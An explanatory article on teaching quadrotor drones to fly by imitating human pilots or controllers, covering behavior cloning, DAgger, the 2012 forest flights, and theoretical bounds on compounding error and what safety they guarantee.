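# Teaching drones to fly by imitating pilots and controllers: how it works, how it fails and what safety it can guarantee

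## How a drone learns to fly by copying, and why the copy drifts

Imitation learning is a family of machine learning methods that train a robot to reproduce an expert's behavior. Engineers use it where they cannot easily write out the rules, and where learning by trial and error would cause too many crashes. For drones, the expert can be a human pilot or a conventional control algorithm that flies well but needs more computing power or better information than a small drone has on board. The trained controller is usually a neural network that turns camera images and motion measurements into flight commands many times a second. The approach goes back to ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a road vehicle from camera images. Controllers trained this way have since flown quadrotors (drones with four propellers) through forests, along orchard rows and through acrobatic maneuvers.

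How closely the network matches its expert on recorded flights is a poor guide to how well it flies, and any claim that the drone is safe has to address this gap first. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a network that had a median error of 0.02 m/s on recorded expert data but completed none of its 60 simulated missions.

### The layers of a quadrotor's control

A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, and it tilts by running some motors faster than others. Flight software controls this in layers, each turning a broad command into a more specific one that is updated more often. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, shows the standard arrangement. A planner supplies a route as a series of positions. The position controller turns the distance to the next position into a desired velocity, and the velocity controller turns the velocity error into a desired acceleration.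 The software converts this acceleration into a total thrust and a desired attitude (the body's orientation). The attitude controller then outputs desired angular rates (how fast the body should rotate about each axis), the rate controller outputs desired torques, and a last step divides thrust and torque among the motors.

The layers run at very different speeds. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quadrotor whose map of the surroundings updates about twice a second, while its trajectory planner runs about 10 times a second and its flight controller about 200 times.

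A policy is the function that turns what the drone senses into a command, and that command can enter this chain at any layer. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a drone to avoid trees in a forest. Their policy set the drone's left-right velocity about 10 times a second and left the balancing to its onboard stabilizer. In *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025) had their network command only the yaw rate, the speed of turning about the vertical axis, 30 times a second. Racing policies usually command a lower layer. In the simulator of *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the policy commands thrust and angular rates 50 times a second, and a rate controller below it runs 500 times a second.

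Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, measured how the choice of layer affects tracking accuracy. They trained otherwise identical networks to command velocity, thrust with angular rates, or the thrust of each rotor. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), so the results show the effect of the layer, not of copying. For comparison they also flew model predictive control (MPC), a conventional controller that repeatedly optimizes a short future trajectory with a model of the vehicle and executes its first command. The table gives the average distance from the intended path in centimeters, for the fastest simulated track and for a racing track with a real drone.

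| Controller and its command | Simulator that matches training | More realistic simulator, 20 ms delay | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, velocity | 197.9 | 176.7 | 200.8 |
| Learned, thrust and angular rates | 12.3 | 14.9 | 53.0 |
| Learned, single rotors | 9.2 | crash | not flown |
| MPC, thrust and angular rates | 3.9 | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| MPC, single rotors | 1.2 | crash | no result |

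With a perfect model, direct rotor control was the most precise option on this track. It was also the first to fail when the aerodynamics and timing differed from the model, and the real system's 60 ms delay made it unusable. The mismatch barely affected velocity commands, but they could not follow a fast track in any condition. For quadrotors with reversible thrust, *AcroRL* (2026) also cites substantially worse results for direct motor commands, and *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the low-level controller with compensating for part of the difference between simulator and vehicle.

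The layer at which a policy issues commands also affects how it can fail. A policy that commands velocity can steer the drone into a tree trunk, but proven software still keeps the aircraft upright. A policy that commands the rotors directly must also keep the drone upright at every step. How a policy flies therefore depends on both the policy and the layers beneath it.

### Fitting the policy to an expert

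A demonstration is a recorded flight that pairs each observation o (an image, say, together with the drone's speed and attitude) with the command a that the expert gave at that moment. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem. With N pairs and a network π whose adjustable weights are θ, training looks for the weights that minimize the mean squared difference between the two commands:

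L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Once the recordings exist, training requires no further contact with the expert and no flying. But the formula has two weaknesses. First, it averages conflicting commands. If the pilot passed some trees on the left and others, in much the same position, on the right, the command with the smallest mean squared error can be to fly straight ahead. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) gives this as a reason to use networks that can represent several distinct answers. Second, the formula weighs errors by their size alone, regardless of their consequences. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) illustrates this with a car near a cliff. If the expert holds the wheel straight once the car has gone over the edge, a learner that drives off the cliff can then imitate the expert very easily.

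Who supplies the commands matters as much as the loss. A human pilot using only a camera view can fly around kinds of branches that no engineer thought to model. But pilots are inconsistent. When Wei and colleagues allowed full manual control, some flights went high over all the trees and others were very slow, so the training results varied. They eventually fixed the height, set the forward speed to 0.6 m/s and let the pilot correct only the yaw. Pilots also take time to react, which delayed the corrections when the pilot in the forest study labelled flights in progress. Because the drone did not respond to those corrections, the pilot exaggerated the turns. Demonstrations are laborious to gather, too. The orchard policy was trained on 31,887 commands, or about 35 minutes of flight, which took an initial session and three further rounds in the field to collect.

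An algorithm avoids these problems because it can label any state that a simulator can produce, including states no pilot would risk, and it always gives the same state the same label. Kumar (2022), in *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks*, collected 800,000 labeled points from an MPC controller for a simulated ground robot. The network trained on them matched the controller when the robot started within the data's range but diverged when it started outside, so even a very large set of labels helps only in the region it covers.

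As the table shows, the algorithm's weakness is its model of the vehicle. The MPC that commanded single rotors followed the track to within 1.2 cm when the simulated air behaved as its equations assumed, but crashed when the air behaved differently. A perfect copy of that controller would have crashed too, so low error against the expert does not make the copy safe when the expert itself is wrong.

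### Distribution shift: the tree the pilot never came near

Even if the expert is good, the vehicle is unchanged and the network fits its demonstrations well, a very small error can still start trouble. A competent pilot flying through a forest spots and avoids each trunk early, so most of the examples that Ross and colleagues recorded showed straight flight with trees off to the side. A network trained on such data produces good commands for that situation.

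In flight, one of the drone's corrections is slightly too weak. This leaves the drone a little closer to the next trunk than the pilot would have been, so the camera image differs a little from those in the recordings. The network's command for this unfamiliar image is likely to be somewhat worse, and it brings the drone closer still. After a second or two the trunk is directly ahead. The drone should turn hard, but the pilot never needed to do that at short range, so the demonstrations contain no examples of it and training has not determined what the network will do.

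Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in flight. Compounding error is the growth of small command errors as each one changes the policy's next observation. Skilled pilots have fewer near misses, so their demonstrations can teach the policy less about recovery. One remedy, DAgger, lets the policy fly and has the expert label the situations it reaches.

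### How bad the drift can get

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated it in a compact form. Let T be the horizon, the number of control steps in the flight. Each step carries a cost between 0 and 1; for a drone this could be 0 on course and 1 for every step after a crash. Let ε be the probability that the policy's command differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that occur when the expert flies. If J stands for the expected total cost of a flight, then

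J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

As long as the policy has agreed with the expert so far, the drone is where the expert would have put it, so the error rate ε still applies. The chance of at least one disagreement over T steps is therefore at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the drone may be somewhere the data never covered. In the worst case, it incurs a cost of 1 on every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

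A 10-second flight at 50 commands a second has T = 500 steps. If the policy disagrees with its expert once in 10,000 steps, then ε = 0.0001, and the chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most 5%. The policy's total error exceeds the expert's by at most 500² × 0.0001 = 25 steps' worth. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, that limit would be 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 steps' worth.

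The ceiling of 25 steps is a worst case, reached only if the mistakes fall at the very start of the flight. If they are spread evenly, half the flight remains after the average mistake, and the ceiling is about 12.5. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point to problems in which the quadratic growth does occur with a cloned policy. Doubling the flight to 20 seconds raises the ceiling from 25 to 100 steps. At 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps, T²ε equals T, and the theorem no longer rules out any outcome, even a crash on the first step of every flight. The orchard drone's battery lasts 13 minutes, so it can fly well past that point.

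Two conditions change this result. The first is that the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that if a single wrong command adds at most u extra steps when the expert takes over afterwards, the excess falls to uTε, which grows only in proportion to flight time. With u = 10, the excess in the example is half a step. However, this ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, which behavior cloning never measures.

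The second is the kind of command, which can be a discrete choice or a continuous number. When the choice is left, right or straight on, it is clear whether the network's command differs from the expert's. A thrust or a velocity is a continuous number that a network will practically never match exactly, so under the strict definition ε is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) makes this objection precise and shows that with continuous commands the error can grow exponentially with the horizon. It also cites a result that, for discrete choices, a suitable loss function removes the penalty for long horizons. The 25 steps are best read more as an illustration of how errors accumulate than as a forecast for a real quadrotor.

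### Shift that the learner does not cause

The theorem covers only the shift caused by the learner's own errors. It assumes that the drone and its surroundings behave in flight as they did during the demonstrations, and this assumption can fail in two ways even if the copy is perfect.

A heavier battery, a worn propeller, a gust or a slower radio link can make the same command produce a different motion. Training on varied vehicles helps. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes one policy that flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 31.9 g and 2.4 kg. Even so, its developers observed vertical oscillations, and a lag of 10 to 30 ms in the velocity measurement was enough to reproduce them in simulation.

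A drone can also fly worse when the scene changes. Wei and colleagues trained their controllers in an orchard with rows 6.10 m apart. In rows outside the training set, all the controllers flew shorter distances before a human had to step in. In late spring their policy completed a walnut row on its own, but in an almond orchard with dense foliage and rows 4.57 m apart, the pilot had to intervene at some protruding branches. They also tried a network originally trained on images from cars and bicycles in city streets, which did poorly, probably because it relied on line-like features that orchards lack.

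The three sources need different remedies. Labels from the learner's own flights help correct its own errors, but they help little with a payload or a type of tree that never appeared in those flights. The sources can also make one another worse. For example, a gust can push the drone into a position near a trunk from which the copy hasn't learned to recover.

### What a safety guarantee has to name

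A claim that a copied controller is safe has a definite meaning only if it specifies four things. The first is the system, which includes the policy, the vehicle, the sensors and the lower control layers. The second is the set of allowed disturbances, such as the strongest wind, the heaviest payload or the longest delay. The third is the safety property, such as "never touches an obstacle" or "stays within half a meter of the path". The fourth is the confidence, which can be the certainty of a proof, a stated probability or an estimate from a number of trials.

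By this measure, the T²ε theorem guarantees less than it seems to. It covers only disturbances already present in the demonstrations. It bounds the average cost over many flights, and in the worked example that bound allows a crash at the start of one flight in twenty. The bound is certain once ε is known, but ε has to be estimated from data. To support ε = 0.0001 with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about 30,000 independent situations without a single disagreement. That is nearly the size of the whole orchard data set, and neighboring video frames are far from independent.

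Test results alone don't show how a learned policy will fly in new conditions. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports 100 simulated trajectories in which a learned policy intruded at most 97.1 mm on an obstacle. In one set of real flights, the quadrotor reached all 12 goals, with 11 legs free of collision and an intrusion of up to 8 cm on the other. These are careful measurements, but extending them to a stronger wind or a different set of obstacles requires more flights or an argument that covers the new conditions.

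## A quadrotor taught by a human pilot to avoid trees

Researchers were copying pilots in flight simulators twenty years before the forest flights of 2012. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) fed logs of simulator flights to an induction program, which produced a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a command). They converted the tree into code for an autopilot, which had to fly the simulated airplane along a strictly defined flight plan.

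Policies trained to imitate a pilot sometimes fly better than the pilot, which researchers call the clean-up effect. A pilot might steer slightly too far left at one moment and slightly too far right at a similar moment later. Fitting a policy averages over such moments, so much of the random error cancels out.

Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023), in *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, saw the effect with 25 amateurs, some of them complete beginners, who flew 472 aerobatic maneuvers in a simulator. They scored every attempt and trained separate networks on all the attempts and on the best 90%, 75% and 60%. For the Split-S, a half roll followed by a half loop downward, four of the best network's five runs scored among the top quarter of the human attempts, but five runs per network is very little evidence. Stricter selection also had a drawback, because for one maneuver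 the network trained on the best 60% started the maneuver only at close to 200 knots, although 140 knots was enough.

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that most pilots make in the same direction. For example, many of the volunteers began the loop of the Split-S before they had finished the roll. Averaging also works only near the paths the pilots flew, and a drone dodging trees soon leaves them.

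### A 420-gram drone and a linear policy

For their forest flights, Ross and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone, a cheap commercial quadrotor that is about 30 cm across and weighs 420 g. Its front camera had a 93-degree field of view and sent 320 × 240 pixel images over WiFi to a separate computer, which returned the commands. The drone moved forward at a fixed speed and height, so the policy controlled only the left-right velocity.

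The policy was a weighted sum, ŷ = wᵀx, where x is a list of about 6,100 numbers and w holds one weight for each. To compute most of these numbers, the software divided the current image into a grid of 15 × 7 overlapping windows and calculated 58 numbers in each. They described the direction of strong edges, the texture, and the optical flow (how fast objects move across the image; closer ones move faster). Another nine numbers covered recent commands, sideways drift and the deviation from the initial heading. Ross and colleagues left color out because it varies with the light and makes trees easy to confuse with the ground.

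They fitted the weights by ridge regression:

w = (XᵀX + R)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the numbers from one image, and y holds the pilot's commands for those images. Without R, this would be ordinary least squares. R penalizes large weights, which keeps a fit with thousands of weights from relying on accidental patterns in the recordings. The researchers set the penalty separately for each type of number so that no type would dominate just by having more entries.

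An engineer can calculate how much each input contributed to such a policy's command. In one frame, the policy commanded a hard left turn of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. One texture measure contributed 0.38, optical flow and a second texture measure 0.05 each, and edges 0.01, while the nonvisual inputs reduced the turn by 0.02.

### DAgger, step by step

DAgger collects the close-range examples that the pilot's own flights lack. It works as follows:

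1. The pilot flies among the trees. The computer records each image with the pilot's command and fits a first policy.
2. That policy flies the drone. The pilot watches the camera stream and moves the joystick as if in control. The computer records these commands but does not send them to the drone.
3. The computer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits the next policy to the whole collection.
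4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that best matches the pilot in the situations it brings about itself.

Suppose the first policy turns too weakly and heads for a trunk. The pilot pushes the joystick hard to the right, which gives the next policy an example of what to do there. Each refit uses the data from every round, because a policy trained only on the latest near misses could lose the ability to fly when the way is clear.

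The expert can also control some of the steps in the early rounds, since a poor first policy may spend much of its flight in situations that a better one would never reach. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that the simplest version, in which the policy alone has control from the second round on, often worked best.

The forest team first tried the method indoors, flying the quadrotor among plastic trees at 0.35 m/s. They used 11 arrangements with up to two obstacles. In one, the policies from the first two rounds failed to avoid an obstacle, while the policy from the third passed both. After three rounds the pilot no longer had to intervene in any arrangement, but the training data had come from these same arrangements.

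### Why the error bound becomes linear

For DAgger, the relevant bound is from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell. Over T steps, the learned policy can do worse than the expert by at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the most that one wrong command can add to the gap if the expert flies the rest of the way.

The proof replaces the expert with the policy one step at a time. If the expert takes over after the policy's first 100 commands instead of its first 99, the only change is who gives the 100th command. Averaged over the flight, the policy and the expert disagree with probability ε, and a disagreement adds at most u to the expected total loss, so each replacement adds at most uε on average. Going from a flight flown entirely by the expert to one flown entirely by the policy takes T replacements, which together add at most uTε.

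In the earlier example with u = 10, lengthening the flight from 10 to 200 seconds raises this bound from 0.5 to 10 steps' worth of extra cost. The T²ε bound for behavior cloning rises from 25 to 10,000 steps' worth.

The bound depends heavily on u. A pilot who takes over at 1.5 m/s with a trunk 20 cm ahead has about 0.13 seconds to avoid it and will probably crash too. A crash adds a cost of 1 at every remaining step, so u can be as large as T, and the bound for the 10-second flight returns to 25. DAgger therefore helps most when the drone still has room to recover.

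For DAgger, the theorem adds a constant that does not grow with flight time, and ε is the error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all rounds. If a weighted sum cannot express what the pilot does, ε stays high however many labels the pilot supplies. The theorem also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. For the 10-second flight, uT is 5,000, which means about 5,000 rounds if constant factors are ignored, and the forest drone had three.

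The forest drone's policy was trained to predict a continuous velocity using squared error. In this setting, the theory guarantees only that the best policy will match the pilot on its own flights about as closely as the best fit to the collected data matches the pilot on that data. The theory does not limit the number of crashes, so the evidence that the forest drone works comes from its test flights.

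### Three difficulties with a human labeler

The first difficulty is that a pilot exaggerates turns when the drone does not respond, and a policy that imitates those turns can quickly get worse. Ross and colleagues therefore added a vertical line to the pilot's video. The line moved with the joystick to show roughly where the command would take the drone, and the pilot's commands improved.

The second difficulty is the pilot's reaction time, because the computer pairs each command with a later image than the one the pilot reacted to. At 10 images a second, a delay of 0.3 seconds is an error of three images, and this matters more the faster the drone flies. The pilot therefore labelled the recording afterwards, at a third of its real speed, so that the same delay spanned only one image. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, had met this problem with simulated aircraft and also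 got better copies of the pilots by compensating for their reaction times.

The third is that DAgger needs labels from wherever the policy goes, but an early policy will crash if nobody stops it. Ross and colleagues let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing, and outdoors they also kept the drone on a light tether. These measures protected the drone but left gaps in the data from just in front of the trunks. In their view, DAgger's guarantee still holds as long as the learner can find a policy that stays inside the region where the pilot lets it fly. The method does not ensure that such a policy exists.

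### The flights of 2012

Outdoors, Ross and colleagues trained one policy in a park with scattered trees and another in dense forest, using three rounds of DAgger for each. For the forest they switched to the AR.Drone 2.0, which had a higher-resolution camera. The distances per failure in the table are approximate.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | one per 12 × 12 m | one per 3 × 3 m |
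| Forward speed | about 1 m/s | about 1.5 m/s |
| Flights for training data | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Test flights of the final policy | 800 m | 400 m |
| Policy, distance per failure | 50 m | 40 m |
| Same, without failures due to narrow view, branches or leaves | 120 m | 120 m |
| Pilot, all obstacles | over 220 m, no failure | 80 m per failure |
| Pilot, trunks only | over 220 m, no failure | 500 m, one thin tree hit |

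Together the flights covered 3.4 km and passed more than 680 trees, but data from 2.2 km of this was used for training. The tree count is also generous, because a tree counted as avoided once it had moved from inside the camera's view to the edge of the image, whether or not the drone had steered around it. In the park, the drone gave a substantial steering command for only 41% of the trees it passed, compared with 54% for the pilot. In the dense forest, the figures were 62% for the drone and 66% for the pilot.

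The distance per failure is more informative. In the dense forest, the policy flew 40 m between failures, which is about 27 seconds of flight. The pilot flew about twice as far, so even a perfect copy of the pilot would have hit something about every 80 m. These averages are imprecise because, at the rates in the table, the test flights would contain only roughly 16 failures in the park and 10 in the forest.

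In the dense forest, the policy from the second round of training flew slightly worse than the first, and the third flew much better than both. This is consistent with DAgger's theory, which guarantees only that some policy in the series will be good. There is some evidence that the training carried over to new trees. In a separate and slightly denser part of the park, the drone flew more than 100 m without a crash, until it reached the limit of its radio link.

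### Failures that more labels could not cure

After the first round, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in plain view. Training on more of the pilot's labels largely fixed this. Of the failures that Ross and colleagues counted, 29.3% came from the camera's narrow field of view and 31.7% from branches, leaves and other obstacles that are hard to see. Excluding these two groups removes 61% of the failures, which is consistent with the rise from about 50 m to 120 m flown per failure in the park.

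Failures caused by the camera's narrow view usually happened just after the drone had avoided a tree. It moved aside for one tree, a second came into view, and the drone swerved back and hit the first one sideways. By then the first tree had left the image. The policy's only inputs were the current image and a fading trace of its own commands, which could be the same whether the space beside the drone held a tree or was empty. The two situations need different commands. A pilot who remembers the tree will label both correctly, but training can only produce a compromise between the labels, so more labeling cannot reduce ε in the bound below a certain level. Ross and colleagues proposed a wider lens or a policy with some memory.

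The training flights contained few branches and leaves, and more examples might have helped the drone avoid them. But the pilot labeled from the same video, in which small branches often did not show up at 320 × 240 pixels, and could not correctly label the ones that were missing. With the better camera in the dense forest, the share of failures involving branches and leaves fell slightly over the rounds. Even there, the pilot hit thin branches and foliage more often than trunks.

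### Learning from interventions

Pilots find it awkward to give commands that the drone ignores, and several later projects had the pilot take over instead. In the orchard flights, Wei and colleagues let the policy fly while the pilot watched. When a branch came too close, the pilot took the controls, flew to safety and handed control back. The software added only the pilot's commands to the data and retrained the network after each round. The pilot no longer had to label every image, and had less reason to exaggerate the commands because he or she could see and feel how the drone responded.

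The method also loses some information, because an intervention starts only once the pilot has noticed the danger, whereas DAgger labels the seconds in which the policy drifts toward the branch. The drone may therefore learn to recover from danger better than it learns to avoid it. Stretches of flight without an intervention add no data, even if the drone flew excellently. The pilot also has to watch the entire flight.

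*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) compared training on demonstrations, on interventions, and on demonstrations followed by an equal number of interventions. Four participants each used all three methods to teach a simulated quadrotor to land within 0.5 m of the center of a small platform. After 20 training flights, the combined method landed successfully in 90.25% of test runs, against 76.25% for demonstrations alone, and used about 38% fewer recorded commands. After only four flights, these two methods did about equally well. Interventions alone did worst because the policy began with random behavior and the participants had to correct almost everything.

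The gain after 20 flights is plausible, because interventions supply examples from the situations where a cloned policy lacks them. But four people and one simulated landing task are limited evidence. The network also received the platform's position from separate vision software, so it did not have to learn to locate the platform in images.

Goecks and colleagues also criticize the forest study because its human observer never directly controls the drone and so cannot guarantee safety. This criticism is too strong, since the pilot could take over in an emergency. The later work uses such takeovers as training data, whereas the forest study used them to protect the drone.

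### Learning from the pilot's gaze

A joystick records what a pilot did but not which tree prompted it. Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) tried to recover this information with an eye tracker in *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*. Their demonstrator flew a simulated AR.Drone through a forest 200 times to find a parked truck. The network learned to predict both the joystick commands and the point on the screen where the demonstrator was looking, and training minimized the sum of the two squared errors. Predicting gaze pushes the network to pick out the parts of the image that mattered to the pilot. Because gaze is an output of the network rather than an input, the drone needs no eye tracker or human observer when it flies on its own.

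In tests with start and target positions not used in training, the gaze-trained network found the truck in 30.5% of runs, compared with 16.8% for an otherwise identical network trained without gaze data. Collision rates were similar, at about 51% with gaze data and 52.5% without. On this evidence, gaze data helped the drone find its target but did little to help it avoid trees. Bera and colleagues attribute the low success rates of both networks mainly to the small number of demonstrations.

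### Human-taught flight by 2026

Ross and colleagues designed their edge and texture measures by hand, whereas later policies learn what to look for in an image. Most developers of fast drones have also turned to teachers other than human pilots. Eschmann and Loianno (2026), in *HyperDrone*, observe that learning from human demonstrations has become a dominant method for robot arms but has not spread comparably among aerial vehicles. For quadrotors, they see policies more often trained to imitate expert policies that have privileged information. One policy trained this way, described in *PILOT* (2026), learned only in simulation and then flew about 15 m through real woods. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) cites racing controllers trained by reinforcement learning that have beaten expert pilots, and describes imitation as a method used alone or as a starting point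 for reinforcement learning.

Human teachers still have an advantage where nobody has a good simulator. Wei and colleagues cite the lack of good simulators as a difficulty in agriculture, and they trained their orchard policy entirely on field data. Its performance in 2025 was still modest, as it flew slowly along tree rows with a pilot ready to step in.

A drone can now learn a short, fixed course from very few demonstrations. In *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), a real quadrotor learned to fly through two gates using raw camera pixels and three or four demonstrations per course. It completed a simple loop in all 10 attempts. On a figure-eight, where parts of the course look alike to the camera, it once repeated a section it had already flown and once entered the lower gate instead of the upper one. The current image did not contain enough information to choose the right command,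 as when the trunk had slipped out of the forest drone's view.

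## Stable systems in which copying provably fails

The forest drone improved because its pilot labeled the policy's own flights, as DAgger requires. Many developers instead train a policy once on recordings and then fly it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a policy trained this way can have a tiny error on the recordings but an exponentially larger error in flight. This can happen even if the vehicle settles by itself after a disturbance and the expert controls it well.

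Exponential growth is far worse than the quadratic growth in the T²ε bound. Suppose a drone is 1 cm off course and the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step. After 50 steps, which is one second at 50 commands a second, the deviation is about 1.17 m (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117). More accurate copying delays this only briefly. A drone that starts 1 mm off course reaches the same deviation about 24 steps later.

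### Exponential stability

Take two runs of the same system. They start in slightly different states x₁ and x₁′ and receive slightly different commands u and u′. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that the gap between the runs always satisfies

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where the sum covers the steps from 1 to t. Both the initial gap and the effect of each wrong command fade by the factor ρ per step. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an initial gap of 1 cm shrinks to half a centimeter in about seven steps. If a wrong command adds another centimeter at every step, the total never exceeds 10 cm, however long the run lasts.

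A system can have this property in open loop, meaning that it holds for any sequence of commands fixed in advance, or in closed loop, with a controller that reacts to the state. Simchowitz and colleagues assume both, with the expert as the controller. These assumptions favor imitation, which makes the negative result more surprising.

### What the theorem rules out

The learner receives only n recorded runs, without the dynamics, and cannot try out commands or query the expert. Its policy must depend only on the current state and be smooth, so that similar states get similar commands. The policy may add random noise to its commands, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state.

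Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of systems and experts in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's data to about εₙ, a number that shrinks as n grows. However, for every learning method that produces such a smooth policy, at least one member of the family gives a flight error of at least

constant × min{1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

L limits how quickly the policy's command changes with the state, and M limits how quickly that rate of change varies. The guaranteed growth in error stops at the second term. Below that level, each additional 100 steps multiply the error by about 130. If εₙ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, canceling that factor takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

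The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it covers both behavior cloning and reinforcement learning from a fixed data set, even if the learner knows the cost it should minimize. A companion theorem shows that the probability of large errors does not shrink as the runs get longer, so these errors aren't confined to rare bad luck.

### Two systems that look the same in the data

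The proof rests on two systems, each with its own expert. The state has two parts, p and q, and the controller can push on each with a command, u and v. With the free parameter of the construction set to 0.4, the equations are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next p | 1.4p + 0.6q + u | −0.9p + 0.6q + u |
| Next q | −0.6p + 0.2q + v | 0.2q + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4p − 0.6q | 0.9p − 0.6q |
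| Expert's v | 0.6p | 0 |

Both systems settle to zero without control input. When each is controlled by its own expert, p becomes zero after one step and q shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step in both systems. If the recordings contain only states with p = 0, the recorded commands are also identical, u = −0.6q and v = 0, so the learner cannot tell which system it has, however much of this data it gets.

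But swapping the experts makes both systems unstable. Expert A in system B multiplies any deviation in p by −2.3 at every step, and expert B in system A multiplies it by 2.3.

No smooth policy that matches the recordings can keep small deviations in p from growing in both systems. Close to zero, a smooth policy is nearly linear, so a copy that matches the recordings has the form u = ap − 0.6q for some number a. The next p is then (1.4 + a)p in system A and (a − 0.9)p in system B. To keep p from growing, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in system A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system B, and these ranges don't overlap. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the magnitude of p grow by 15% per step in either system.

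System A would have remained stable with no command. Although p grows by itself, it also drives q in the opposite direction, and the 0.6q term then pulls p back. The expert's command cancels that term, so a copy that matches the expert on the data also removes what kept the system stable.

The deviation in p comes from an ordinary learning error. In the full construction, half of the runs start in another region, where the expert's command follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. From there, the expert reaches exactly p = 0 after one step, but the copy misses it slightly and ends up in a state that the recordings never contained.

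This argument works only if the learner doesn't know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the copy makes the true system exponentially stable, its flight error is at most a fixed multiple of its error on the data, however long the run. A learner that knew the dynamics could restrict itself to such policies, although the search might take a lot of computation.

### The simulation in which doing nothing won

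Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of system A. They trained networks on 8,192 expert runs and tested them over up to 32 steps, from 16 starting states with each of five random seeds. They measured how far the state moved from zero in the direction in which the expert keeps it at zero.

A network trained by ordinary behavior cloning with squared error made errors that compounded rapidly. As training went on, its error on held-out expert data fell while its error in the runs rose, so choosing the network with the lowest held-out error would have meant choosing a poor one. With zero commands, or even random ones, the system strayed further at first, but these errors did not build up, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

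This comparison favors doing nothing, because it measures only how far the system strays, not whether the policy carries out the expert's task. A drone that receives no steering commands, for example, will not fly around a tree. Still, the simulation does show that the copy's reactions caused the harm, since the system would have recovered without them.

### Why unstable systems are worse

Policies outside the theorem's restrictions can avoid exponential error growth in a stable system. When the system is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid it in the worst case from expert recordings alone, even if the policy is random or abrupt, or has a memory. In their construction, the error can double at every step, up to a limit, although the expert keeps the system perfectly under control.

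Unlike a stable system, an unstable one has no safe default. If the policy does nothing, the deviation grows, so it has to react, but the recordings don't show which reaction is right. Suppose there is only one direction of motion, and the deviation is multiplied by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, but the policy doesn't know which. It can apply the correction for one case and then the correction for the other. At worst, a deviation of 1 cm becomes 2.2 cm and then zero. With many directions, there can be more combinations to try than there are steps.

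The theorem therefore needs a system with many dimensions. It requires T ≤ ½e^(d/8), where T is the number of steps and d is the number of values that describe the state. For a run of 500 steps, d must be at least 56. The usual rigid-body model of a quadrotor has 12 values (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation), for which the condition allows only two steps. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for unstable systems, but it doesn't prove that copying a quadrotor controller must fail.

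### Why discrete commands are easier

The prospects for copying are much better when the expert chooses from a short list of commands. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied policies that assign a probability to each command. Training with the log loss penalizes a policy more when it gives less probability to the command the expert chose.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) bounds the excess cost by T log|Π|/n for an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. T is the number of steps in a flight, n is the number of recorded flights, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's. With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded flights of 500 steps, the bound is about 7 steps' worth of extra cost, leaving out constant factors. Doubling the flight length only doubles the bound. If the expert may act differently in the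 same situation, the bound becomes T√(log|Π|/n), or about 59 steps' worth.

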